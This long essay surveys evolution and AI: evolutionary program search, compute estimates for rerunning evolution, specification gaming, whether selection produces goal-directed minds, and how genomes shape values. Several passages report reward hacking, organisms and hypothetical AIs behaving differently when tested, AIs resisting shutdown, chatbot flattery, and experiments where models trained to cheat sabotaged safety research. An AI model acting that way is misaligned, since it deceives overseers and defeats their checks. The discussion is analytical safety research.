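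*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) let a language-model agent run its own experiments on a program between evaluations. On two design tasks, this produced better programs than an otherwise identical system without experiments, and needed far fewer evaluations to reach the same quality. The improvement came from understanding the candidates better rather than from selecting among more of them. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) claims in its title that simpler searches do about as well. If so, the language model may explain more of these systems' success than the evolutionary procedure does.

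A person still has to define how candidates are scored, which can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In mathematics, a program can often check whether a construction is valid and measure how good it is, but few people could write a program that scores how good a school is or how fair a contract is.

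### Repeating natural evolution

Some researchers have considered repeating natural selection on a computer. Since it produced human intelligence once, a powerful enough computer should be able to produce it again the same way. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power required. They assumed that about 10²⁵ neurons, most of them in insects, were alive at any time over a billion years. If a simple model of one neuron takes 1,000 operations per second, simulating the billion years in one year would take 10³⁷ operations per second. Their full range, allowing for simpler and more detailed models, was 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second.

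Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) gave another estimate. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at a time, most of them comparable to tiny worms, with brains that perform around 10,000 operations per second. Over a billion years this comes to roughly 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave this figure a weight of only 10% in a forecast of how much computation transformative AI would need, because other ways of building it seemed to need less.

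The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ is 200 trillion times as large. A modern AI chip performs roughly 10¹² operations per joule, so 10⁴¹ operations would use about as much energy as the world now consumes in 100 million years.

Most natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence, and much of it acted on traits like disease resistance. An engineer could skip that and select directly for intelligence, which could take far less computation. But these estimates cover only nervous systems and leave out the bodies, weather and predators that made intelligence useful. Nobody knows how much of this a simulation would need to include.

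The fact that evolution produced intelligent life on Earth also doesn't, alone, show that a repeat would work. Intelligent life might evolve on one suitable planet in ten, or on only one in 10²⁰ in a universe with many more planets than that. In both cases, everyone who asks about the odds lives on a planet where it evolved. If the odds were one in 10²⁰, an engineer might have to rerun the whole of evolution 10²⁰ times.

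Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that this bias couldn't have produced. Crows and octopuses solve problems well, and they evolved this ability separately from humans. Humans would exist even if crows were stupid, so clever crows are evidence that some steps towards intelligence are fairly easy. They aren't evidence about steps before the common ancestor of crows and humans, or about the step from clever animals to people who build computers. Some philosophers think that one's own existence also favours theories on which there are many observers, which would make it likely that intelligence evolves easily. Others reject this reasoning.

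### Survival as the score

Survival seems to provide a score that no one has to design. In Shkolnikov's Petri dish, for example, no controller received a reward for approaching food, yet controllers that approached it persisted. An engineer can go further and let selection determine what each agent finds rewarding.

David Ackley and Michael Littman used selection to train simulated agents in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991). The agents lived in a world with plants to eat and predators to avoid, and reproduced if they gathered enough energy. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. One rated how good the current situation was and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions, and learned during the agent's life to reach situations with higher ratings. Selection thus shaped what the agents learned to pursue. Populations with both evolution and learning survived better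 than populations with only one of them. Ackley and Littman followed one successful population far beyond the planned end of the experiment, and it eventually died out too.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto turned this into a definition in 2009, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* The best reward function is

*r*\* = the *r* that maximises E[*F*(life of an agent that learns from *r*)]

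where *F* is fitness and E is the average over the environments the agent might meet. In one test, an agent lived on a grid with food in one place and water in another. Its fitness was the number of time steps on which it wasn't hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Singh and colleagues searched through many reward functions by computer. The best ones penalised thirst as well as hunger, although thirst didn't count towards fitness. An agent that cared only about hunger took too long to learn that it had to drink first.

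In another test, food appeared in boxes only during the second half of the agents' lives. The best reward function rewarded them for opening boxes from the start, so they already had the skill when it became useful. These results are useful to engineers because they show that an agent can do better when the reward it learns from differs from the score the engineer cares about. But selection still depended on the designers' choices. Singh and colleagues chose what counted as fitness, and Ackley and Littman decided how much energy a plant contained and how much an agent needed to reproduce.

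### High scores without the intended result

Lehman and colleagues collected stories from researchers whose evolved programs achieved a high score in ways that defeated the score's purpose. In one, from the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and selected those with the highest average speed over ten seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but the creatures became tall and stiff and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

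Programs that repair other programs have produced similar results. One of them, GenProg, had to fix faulty list-sorting software, and the test checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the software return an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In another experiment, programs were scored on how closely their output matched the correct answers in a set of files. One program deleted the files, and it and all its competitors then got perfect scores.

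In these cases the researchers had written a poor scoring rule. A case from Charles Ofria is more worrying because it began with an attempt to remove unwanted organisms. Ofria wanted to stop self-copying digital organisms from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation appeared, the system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise again. The test always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

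Ofria then made the test inputs look like those in the main environment. The organisms next evolved to randomise whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could still copy faster later. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main environment and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors. Organisms that happened to behave differently in the test had left more descendants, without any awareness that they were being tested.

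### Competition among AI systems

AI systems might come under such selection without anyone setting up an experiment. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that Lewontin's three principles already apply to them. AI systems differ, some spread more widely than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones into the next generation. Hendrycks predicts that because companies and armies compete, they will adopt whichever systems work best and give them more and more freedom to act. He expects these systems to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. Animals evolve to help each other mainly when they are relatives or can return the favour, and Hendrycks doubts that either condition would protect humans from much more capable AI systems.

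*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, applies the argument's term "selfish" to any trait that expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs is selfish, whatever its intentions.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's principles cover two very different processes. Selection in the wild is blind, because nobody chooses which animals breed, and it usually favours those that look after themselves. Under domestication, people choose which animals breed, and they have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Strong selection and fierce competition to be chosen therefore led to the opposite of selfishness. Developers now decide which AI systems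 to copy, change or discard. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that selection applies to AI, but then predicts results typical only of blind selection.

They add that animals get their genes almost entirely from their parents, while AI companies borrow ideas from many competitors and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Such borrowing and redesign break up the long lineages in which selection builds complex traits step by step.

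Competition between companies could still produce results that nobody wants. Boudry and Friederich answer that air travel and nuclear power became safer despite commercial pressure, because customers and regulators demanded it. They concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators will find it harder to list everything that can go wrong, and that engineers understand AI systems less well than aeroplanes. On the second point, they note that farmers bred animals successfully for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

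The comparison with aeroplanes works only when the people who choose a product also suffer from its faults and can see them. Plane crashes kill passengers and make the news. A company that buys a persuasive sales chatbot may profit when the chatbot misleads customers, who may never notice. Boudry and Friederich allow for part of this when they say that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs and may build AI systems that kill. They are right that competition alone gives no reason to expect an AI that wants to survive. But under Hendrycks's broad definition, a chatbot that gains influence by misleading people is already selfish, and human buyers could select for that without blind evolution.

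Another objection is that an AI could recognise which traits its developers select against and hide them. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is circular, because an AI would need selfish aims before it had any reason to hide them. But Ofria's organisms evolved to evade a test without having any aims. If developers keep every system that passes a safety test, a system that behaves well only during tests will spread as easily as one that always behaves well, and more easily if users prefer what it does afterwards. Ofria eventually stopped the evasion, but only after noticing that copying speeds were rising when they should have stayed level.

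Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that have "gone feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money. Blind selection could then favour systems that resist being switched off. To prevent this, Boudry and Friederich want people to keep control over which systems get copied. They also think that a very intelligent AI that had escaped human control would probably design its successors instead of leaving them to chance, so they would depend on its existing goals.

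## Do evolved creatures pursue what they were selected for?

Selection favours animals or programs that leave copies of themselves, but they need not want to do so. Humans are the usual example. Natural selection shaped the human brain through its effects on reproduction, yet people want food, sex, friendship and status, and many use contraception. Some AI researchers conclude that training an AI towards a target may likewise produce an AI that pursues something else. That would be a problem for alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue what their developers intend, and for anyone who hoped to make an AI care about survival by selecting for it.

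### Taste buds and squirrels

In 1992 the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce. In a passage that LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes, Tooby and Cosmides explain that selection can't adjust an individual's behaviour to suit its specific situation. If it could, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins might start finding lettuce delicious.

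Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the idea in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), arguing that the history that explains why a thing exists doesn't give it a goal. Ancestors who liked sugar and fat found more of the scarcest foods and left more descendants, so the taste for them spread. People still have that taste, even though ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors ate, and overeating can now make it harder to find a partner. Yudkowsky compares taste buds to a screwdriver made for cross-head screws, which doesn't change shape when its owner needs to turn a flat-head one.

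*Thou Art Godshatter*, another of Yudkowsky's 2007 essays, explains why humans didn't evolve a desire for fitness itself. Such a desire would seem more useful than a liking for sugar, because a person who had it would give up ice cream on learning that it was harmful. But an animal with only that desire would have to work out that eating fat in autumn leads to surviving the winter, mating in spring and having young in summer. Brains that learn from rewards existed for millions of years before any brain could reason like this, and rewards for eating, nest-building and sex worked without such reasoning. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get what they already liked. Replacing all those likings with a single desire for fitness would have required many changes at once, and nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century.

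Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to AI in their 2025 book and in its online supplement *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. Squirrels bury nuts because they have an urge to, probably without knowing that the nuts will be food in winter. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced. These urges are proxies for fitness, which means they promote it in some environments but not in others. Yudkowsky and Soares expect similar results from gradient descent, because it strengthens whatever mechanism most easily produces the rewarded behaviour. Their example is flattery. Developers often reward chatbots for answers that users approve of, and a chatbot could earn these rewards by seeking approval as well as by trying to help. Some chatbots have kept flattering users who were losing touch with reality.

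In outline, the argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection shaped humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans pursue other things, often at the expense of their fitness.
3. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the respects that explain this gap.
4. Training an AI for some target can therefore produce an AI that pursues something else.
5. If the AI were powerful enough, the difference would probably be disastrous.

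### Was fitness the target?

Kaj Sotala disputes the opening step in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, using the example of a breeder who selects moths for light colour. Out of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. The breeder breeds all 36 of the lightest moths, 36 of the intermediate ones and 8 of the darkest. If each of these moths contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, the 120 light variants become 5,400 and the 80 dark ones become 2,600. The light variant therefore has a fitness of 45 new copies per original copy, and the dark variant 32.5. But the breeder was selecting for lightness, and these fitnesses only measure how strongly the breeding favoured it.

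Sotala argues that the same holds when birds, rather than a breeder, determine which moths survive. *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports this reading by arguing that each of the four definitions of fitness it examines can measure the intensity of selection. On this view, selection favoured many separate traits in humans, such as sexual jealousy and caring about one's children, and people still have them. The traits that natural selection favoured also kept changing, whereas engineers can reward the same thing throughout training. Sotala therefore sees the human case as weak evidence that an AI would keep the goals its developers trained into it.

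The hawk and dove example showed that selection doesn't steadily raise fitness, so the opening step of the argument about AI is too simple. But a more careful version still works. It requires only that desires spread according to their effects on reproduction, and that most desires are for things other than reproduction. The moth example doesn't show this difference between what is selected for and what is desired, because the breeder can directly see the colour they want. Selection acts on an animal's desires only through its behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from different desires. A squirrel that buried nuts as part of a plan to have descendants could do as well in an ordinary winter as one that buried them on an urge.

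Sotala's account is also hard to test, because if the target of selection is whichever traits selection favoured, organisms will have those traits almost by definition.

### Do people pursue fitness?

Sotala also doubts that contraception marks a break with the past. Some hunter-gatherers limit their families by killing or neglecting newborns, so the desire for sex was probably never enough for children to reach adulthood, and parents also had to want them. Most people still want children. In a 2022 survey, only 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any.

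A commenter on the essay replied that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and uses a lot of energy. The same commenter pointed to sperm donation, through which many healthy men could have hundreds of genetic children with very little effort. A few have done so, including a Dutch donor with at least 550 children, whom a court barred in 2023 from donating to new parents. Hardly anyone else tries. Sotala answers that there were no sperm banks when human desires evolved, so selection never favoured an urge to use them. That is true, but Yudkowsky gives the same explanation for why people eat ice cream, and it explains why human desires differ from fitness rather than showing that they match it.

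People's use of contraception suggests that they are not simply pursuing fitness badly. *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a reply to Soares that its author later marked as deprecated, raises the possibility of a mediocre maximiser that relies on proxies. Such a maximiser would change its behaviour when it learned that a proxy had stopped working, so it would give up contraception once it understood the effect on its fitness. Most people who use contraception know that it prevents pregnancy and use it for that reason.

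In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell judges humans by how well their genes have done, regardless of what individual people want. He estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. He also argues that if intelligence tended to turn species away from reproduction, archaeologists might have found the ruins of other intelligent species that died out, but they haven't.

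Critics object that selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals. A gene can therefore spread while lowering the average number of offspring, as hawks did among doves, and a gene that would have made the species more numerous can disappear. Cannell replies that selection also acts between groups and species, which limits this kind of damage. The critics answer that most selection happens within populations. They add that any process looks successful if people pick one of its most extreme results afterwards and call that the aim.

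The critics have the stronger case, at least about what selection favours. The missing ruins are also weak evidence, because only one lineage on Earth is known to have built cities, so there were few chances to see another fail. But Cannell is right that an agent with other goals can do very well by the original standard for a long time, a point usually missing from the argument. Farming and medicine made humans far more numerous, and people developed both for reasons that had little to do with spreading their genes.

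Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has questioned the standard itself. In the broadest sense, natural selection favours whatever is good at existing, including ideas, tools and rocks as well as genes. Humanity may be doing very well by that measure, because it could one day spread to other galaxies, even though few people spend their lives working towards that.

One reply to Grace is that the history of life fits many descriptions of the target. The target might be the number of DNA molecules, the number of copies of the same information in any molecule, or the survival of anything recognisably human. Until now, success by one of these standards has meant success by the others. But if people one day replaced their DNA with something else, or lived on as computer simulations, they would succeed completely by some standards and fail completely by others. We can't tell from the past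 which standard is right. An AI's developers would face the same ambiguity, except that they would care a great deal about which description the AI had adopted.

### Is training an AI like natural selection?

Pope (2023) argues against the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. According to *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope's essay won first prize in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research.

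Pope's main argument starts from a distinction that Zador also drew, between evolution and learning within a lifetime. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. Selection then makes one small change to the mix of genes in the population, and death erases what the brain learned, apart from what culture preserves. Evolution cannot correct a person's habits as they are learned, even if they reduce fitness. AI developers, by contrast, adjust the network that acts, and they can train against behaviour they don't like.

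To repeat evolution's result, a developer would have to create an inner learning process whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and never supervise it. Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this.

Pope also argues that ancient and modern humans are more like two copies of the same system that learned from different data than like one system that was trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. People who like ice cream, for example, learned to like it by eating it. The difference between ancient and modern humans therefore doesn't show how a trained system behaves in a new situation. A hunter-gatherer who moved to a city as an adult would be a closer parallel.

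This objection is serious and rules out any simple inference from ice cream to AI, but some of the gap remains. Selection gave the brain a reward for sweetness that no longer tracks reproduction well, so the outer process did produce an inner objective that differs from fitness.

There is also more than one way to match the two levels with AI. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to evolution, and a single session with a trained model to a lifetime. Under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the slope of fitness, much as gradient descent follows the slope of the loss. Buckman concedes that the match is imperfect because, for example, a large language model can already do far more at the start of a session than a newborn baby can. Under Buckman's comparison, an AI that reasons at great length about a hard problem without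 supervision comes closer to the conditions that Pope considers very unlikely.

The order in which abilities appear matters more than either comparison suggests. In Yudkowsky's account, animals evolved urges rather than a desire for fitness because their brains had no concept of fitness. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and human welfare from text before developers begin to reward their behaviour. Training can therefore connect rewards to concepts the model already has, so an AI is less likely to end up with only squirrel-like urges. The AI might still try either to help people or to win their approval, because it knows both concepts and the rewards may fit either.

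Dogs may be a better comparison than wild animals, as the forum essay on selective breeding argued, because breeders choose what to reward. Dogs are gentler than wolves, and most have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has similarly suggested that if careful breeders selected people for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, those people would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour, although this might not hold for minds far beyond that range.

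A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares heads, replied with the example of tigers. Their prey have trouble telling orange from green, so selection for being hard for prey to see allowed tigers to be bright orange, a colour that humans notice at once. Similarly, dog breeders wanted pugs with flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. AI training could produce unexpected traits wherever developers don't look, and neural networks can differ in many more ways than dogs can.

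Critics of this reply point out that gradient descent tends to find fairly simple solutions, so networks don't vary in every way that the tests allow. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the comparison with evolution, one character objects that engineers train AI systems for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for. If the critics are right, developers should worry less about bizarre hidden goals and more about simple ones that their examples didn't rule out, such as winning approval. The essay on dogs describes a similar worry, that superintelligent dogs would replace their owners with better ones who love them more and play with them more.

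### How far would the goals diverge?

The human case shows that a process can select minds by one standard and produce minds that pursue other goals. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares separates this from the more controversial claim that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness.

Human values include something close to fitness, since most people want children and care about them deeply. A man who raises two children when he could have had 200 through sperm banks has about 1% of the descendants he could have had, but he isn't hostile to having descendants. An AI that valued people in the same way might look after them well and use almost everything else for its own purposes. Or it might find a substitute that it liked better than real people, much as people found ways to have sex without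 having children. Humans show both patterns, so their case doesn't show which one to expect from an AI.

Sotala accepts that an AI's goals might diverge from its training to some unknown degree, and objects only to predicting a catastrophe from the human record. Ancient people could not eradicate smallpox, for example, but they would have understood why somebody wanted to. A critic answers that broad desires like this one lead to the most unfamiliar actions, because people find new ways to satisfy them as their knowledge grows. Both points seem right. A familiar desire can lead to vaccines or to junk food, depending on what the desire is for and what the person is able to do.

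Humans are also just one case. Squirrels and beavers add little evidence, because an animal without the concept of fitness couldn't have wanted it anyway. Suppose we treat humans as a random example of how capable minds arise, and use them to estimate how often such minds end up with goals that differ from the standard that shaped them. If we start by treating every frequency from 0% to 100% as equally likely, one case of divergence leaves a 95% range from 16% to 99%. Even this range is too narrow, since natural selection is hardly a random example of the methods used to train AI. The estimate also leaves out how much harm the divergence does.

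The human case therefore supports the claim that goals can diverge from a training target, but gives very little evidence that they will diverge disastrously. Yudkowsky and Soares need other arguments to show the latter. Lawfare's review of their book likewise lists the difficulty of alignment among three questions they leave open.

Experiments on AI systems provide more direct evidence. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. Later that year, researchers at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage safety research. When they told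 the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. Training can produce harmful tendencies that nobody rewarded, but small changes to the training can prevent them.

### What a perfect fitness score would leave open

Measuring fitness correctly isn't enough to ensure that an AI cares about its own fitness. Suppose a simulator counts every agent's descendants without error. One agent wants descendants, and another only likes warm places. If food and mates are always in warm places, the two agents may behave identically and get the same score. To select against the agent that only likes warmth, a designer would have to change the simulated world so that some warm places contained no food. Even then, selection might favour an agent that liked warmth and the smell of food over one that wanted descendants.

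Selection for fitness can even work against agents that want only fitness. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, agents that disliked both thirst and hunger learned faster and did better than agents that disliked only hunger, even though only hunger counted towards fitness. An agent that wanted only descendants would have much more to learn before it could act on that desire, and might die before learning it.

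An engineer could skip selection and instruct a language model to maximise its fitness, since the model already has the concept of fitness. That might work better, but the goal would then come from the engineer's instructions rather than from selection.

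## Do evolved solutions contain values?

Evolution had a large part in making people care about many things, though they don't pursue fitness. An AI trained on living things might therefore learn what they care about, as well as how their proteins work. That depends on what counts as a value and on where an animal's values are stored.

### Function, preference and moral value

A trait's selected function is the effect that explains why selection kept the trait. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped ancestors leave descendants, so pumping is the function. An agent's preference is a state that leads it to seek one outcome over another, and its values are the things it cares about for their own sake. Calling something a function, a preference or a value does not imply that it is morally good.

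Triosephosphate isomerase, an enzyme that helps cells break down sugar, has a function but no preferences. It converts its target molecule in a test tube just as it does in a cell. Its speed benefits any organism that makes it, whether a child or the malaria parasite in the child's blood.

A tick is a harder case. In the 1930s the biologist Jakob von Uexküll described how a female tick waits on a twig until she smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off, and then lets go. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a bare patch and drinks. She will drink any liquid at the right temperature. The function of this sequence is to get blood for making eggs. But each step might be a reflex, with nothing in the tick that represents blood, or she might feel something like hunger. The function is the same in both cases, so we can't infer from it whether the tick wants anything. It also doesn't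 make her feeding good, since ticks give people Lyme disease.

In a human, all three can differ. Selection may have kept jealousy because it helped ancestors keep a partner and have children. A jealous man wants his partner to stop seeing someone else, and he would probably want this just as much after a vasectomy. He may also think his jealousy is unfair and wish he didn't feel it.

### Meaning from selection

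Some philosophers think a trait's function explains more than why the trait exists. In the 1980s and 1990s, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed theories in which a trait's function is whatever effect past selection favoured. These theories explain how a trait can malfunction. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because selection favoured pumping in its ancestors' hearts. Millikan and Neander also used functions to explain how a brain state can be about something in the world, an approach called teleosemantics.

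A frog, for example, snaps at small dark things that move past. These are usually flies, but it will also snap at a lead pellet. On Millikan's theory, the signal in the frog's brain means roughly "food", because snapping and swallowing do their job only if the thing is food, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. On Neander's theory, the signal means something like "small, dark and moving", because the frog's visual system evolved to respond to those features. On this view, the frog has seen the pellet correctly, even though eating it does no good.

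Desires raise the same difficulty. A taste for sweetness spread because sweet foods contained sugar, sugar provided energy, and energy helped ancestors have children. All three facts are part of the explanation, so the history doesn't show whether someone who buys a diet drink wants sweetness, energy or children. Their behaviour is more informative, because they buy the drink knowing it contains no sugar.

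Even if one of these theories is right about meaning, having a function isn't the same as caring. A failing kidney does badly at what it evolved to do, but this doesn't matter to the kidney. Caring might also exist without a function. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling, by chance, an exact copy of a man. The copy has no ancestors, so on selected-effect theories its heart has no function and its brain states are not yet about anything. Millikan and Neander accepted this conclusion. But if the copy burned its hand and screamed, most people would find it hard to believe that it didn't mind. Selection can explain how creatures came to care about things, but the caring itself seems to depend on what is going on in the creature now.

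### Can a genome specify a concept?

If values depend on an animal's present state, the obvious place to look for them is its brain. But the genome helps build the brain, so it might still contain the values in some form, such as an instruction to fear death or love one's family.

Alex Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) argues that this is very unlikely, starting with a problem in AI. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. They expect it to learn a concept of trees during training but can't know in advance which parts of the network will represent that concept. They therefore can't write a program beforehand that finds the concept and rewards the AI for thinking about more trees.

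A genome faces the same obstacle. Turner thinks that the cortex, the outer part of the brain, starts out with mostly random connections, so each person's concepts end up in unpredictable places. If so, no gene can wire up a circuit that makes someone afraid when they think about death. Turner applies the same argument to thoughts about family, status, cheating on a partner and seeking power. Signals from the senses are different. The nerve cells that leave the eye are in predictable places, so a genome could build a simple detector for cute faces and connect it to a reward.

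One possible objection is that concepts form in predictable positions relative to each other in the brain, with edges in one area, shapes in the next and people further along. Turner replies that the brains of people who are blind from birth are organised very differently. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss that concept in their brains, yet they still care about other people.

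Critics proposed several other ways for a genome to reach a learned concept:

- **Through the body.** Animals regulated hunger and danger long before they had a cortex. The cortex learns to predict signals from these older systems, so its concepts become tied to them. Thinking about a threatening stranger with a weapon, for example, sets off bodily fear.
- **Through a rough stand-in.** A newly hatched chick follows any large thing that moves nearby, which is normally its mother. It then learns what she looks like in detail. If a human is there instead, the chick follows the human.
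- **Through examples.** A genome might store the equivalent of ten crude pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, a circuit could search for whichever neuron responded most strongly to all ten.

Turner answered that the chick relies on things it can see directly, which a genome can reach anyway, and asked for evidence that the bodily route extends to abstract concepts. The proposal about examples is possible in theory, but nobody has shown that brains work this way. A defender of Turner's view added that adults often have to explain to children that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. If the fear of death were wired to the concept, children should become afraid as soon as they understood it. Turner first put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting kinds of thought at less than 4%, raised it to 8% after a discussion, and later lowered it to 3%.

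Those figures imply more confidence than the argument justifies. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that genes influence what people come to value, and much of their dispute is about whether encoding a rough proxy for a concept counts as specifying it. On either view, a genome contains at most some cues and reactions that usually lead a child who grows up in a family to love that family.

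The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has objected that people's values are partly heritable. Twin studies find that genes contribute to differences in political and religious attitudes. But genes also contribute to differences in how much television children watch, and no genome contains a concept of television. Genes presumably affect general traits, such as restlessness, that make television more or less appealing. A reply to Miller's *The heritability of human values* estimates that describing the brain's innate reward circuits might take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything one adult desires might take millions or billions.

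### Reward circuits that steer learning

The neuroscience researcher Steven Byrnes has tried to work out how such a short description could lead to something like compassion. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* divides the brain into two systems. The larger, which includes the cortex, learns almost everything from experience. The smaller, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, takes up less than a tenth of the brain and contains reactions that the genome specifies. It has its own simple processing of sights, sounds and smells. In mice, for instance, a dark shape expanding in the upper visual field triggers running, because it is often a bird of prey.

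Byrnes explains a fear of spiders as follows:

1. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to something small that skitters.
2. The person tenses up, and their attention jumps to the spider.
3. Another part of the brain learns to predict this alarm from whatever the cortex is representing at that moment, which is now mostly the spider.
4. Later, the learned concept of a spider can set off the alarm by itself, for example when somebody says that there is one behind you.

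The genome supplies a detector, an alarm response and a learning rule. Experience then connects the alarm to the concept of a spider, so the genome doesn't have to encode where the brain represents that concept.

One objection to Byrnes's proposal is that this learning isn't selective enough, because a person who sees a spider land on an exercise bike would become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepts that this happens, but only very slightly. Suppose each experience closes a tenth of the gap between the alarm a person expects and the alarm they get, where a full reaction counts as 1. One spider would raise their alarm at exercise bikes from 0 to 0.1, which they might not notice. Spiders on five different bikes would raise it to 0.41, and ten bikes without spiders after that would bring it down to 0.14.

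Compassion is harder to explain, because no simple detector can sense another person's feelings. Byrnes suggests that people first learn a concept of pleasure from their own bodily feelings, and learn that pleasure goes with smiling. When they see somebody else smile, a brainstem reaction to other people briefly turns their attention away from their own body. The smile then activates the concept of pleasure, which weakly activates the pleasure signal itself. The innate system treats this signal as information about the other person, and makes it rewarding if that person is a friend and unpleasant if they are an enemy. The brain stops learning during these moments, so it doesn't unlearn the connection when the viewer's own body feels no pleasure.

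Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictions, but calls the specific social instincts speculative. If something like this account is right, the genome supplies only a few innate reactions, and a person's compassion also depends on years of experience with other people.

### Pair bonds in voles

Experiments on voles, small mouse-like rodents, have tested how genes contribute to attachment between mates. Prairie voles usually form lasting pairs, while meadow voles live alone and mate with several partners. In the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward system, male prairie voles have many more V1a receptors, which respond to the hormone vasopressin, than male meadow voles do.

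Lim, Wang and colleagues (2004), in *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species*, used a virus to add the prairie vole's receptor gene to this area in male meadow voles. The treated males had about three times as many receptors there as the control animals, close to the level in prairie voles. Each male spent 24 hours with a female, then had a three-hour test in which he could sit beside her or beside a female he had never met. All 11 treated males spent more time huddling with their partner than with the other female, compared with 12 of the 20 control males. If the treated males had no preference, the chance of all 11 favouring their partner would be one in 2,048.

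The preference disappeared when the researchers gave the males a drug that blocks one type of receptor for dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. Lim and colleagues suggest that the extra V1a receptors help the brain connect the reward of sex with the smell of a particular female. This resembles Byrnes's account, because the added gene changed how easily reward became attached to whichever female the male was with. The gene couldn't identify the partner, whom he met only as an adult. The males didn't become like prairie voles in every respect, since they took no more care of pups by the usual measures.

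Later work complicated this account. Lim and colleagues thought a stretch of repetitive DNA near the receptor gene might explain why some vole species pair up, because prairie voles have it and meadow voles lack it. In 2006 Sabine Fink and colleagues found similar stretches in many vole species that don't form pairs. In 2022 Jack Taylor and colleagues used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable the V1a receptor in Syrian hamsters. They expected aggression and social communication to decrease, but both increased.

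Researchers used gene editing to breed three lines of prairie voles without the receptor for oxytocin, a related hormone. *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* reports that the animals still preferred their partners and raised their young. This was also a surprise, because drugs that block the receptor had prevented prairie voles from forming pairs. Devanand Manoli, who helped lead the work, told Science News that pairing may be too important to the species to have a "single point of failure" (*Prairie voles can find partners just fine without the 'love hormone' oxytocin*). Manoli also wondered whether the older drugs had affected other molecules. Larry Young, who worked on the 2004 experiment, rejects this and calls the usual drug very selective (Science News Explores, *Prairie voles can couple up even without the 'love hormone'*).

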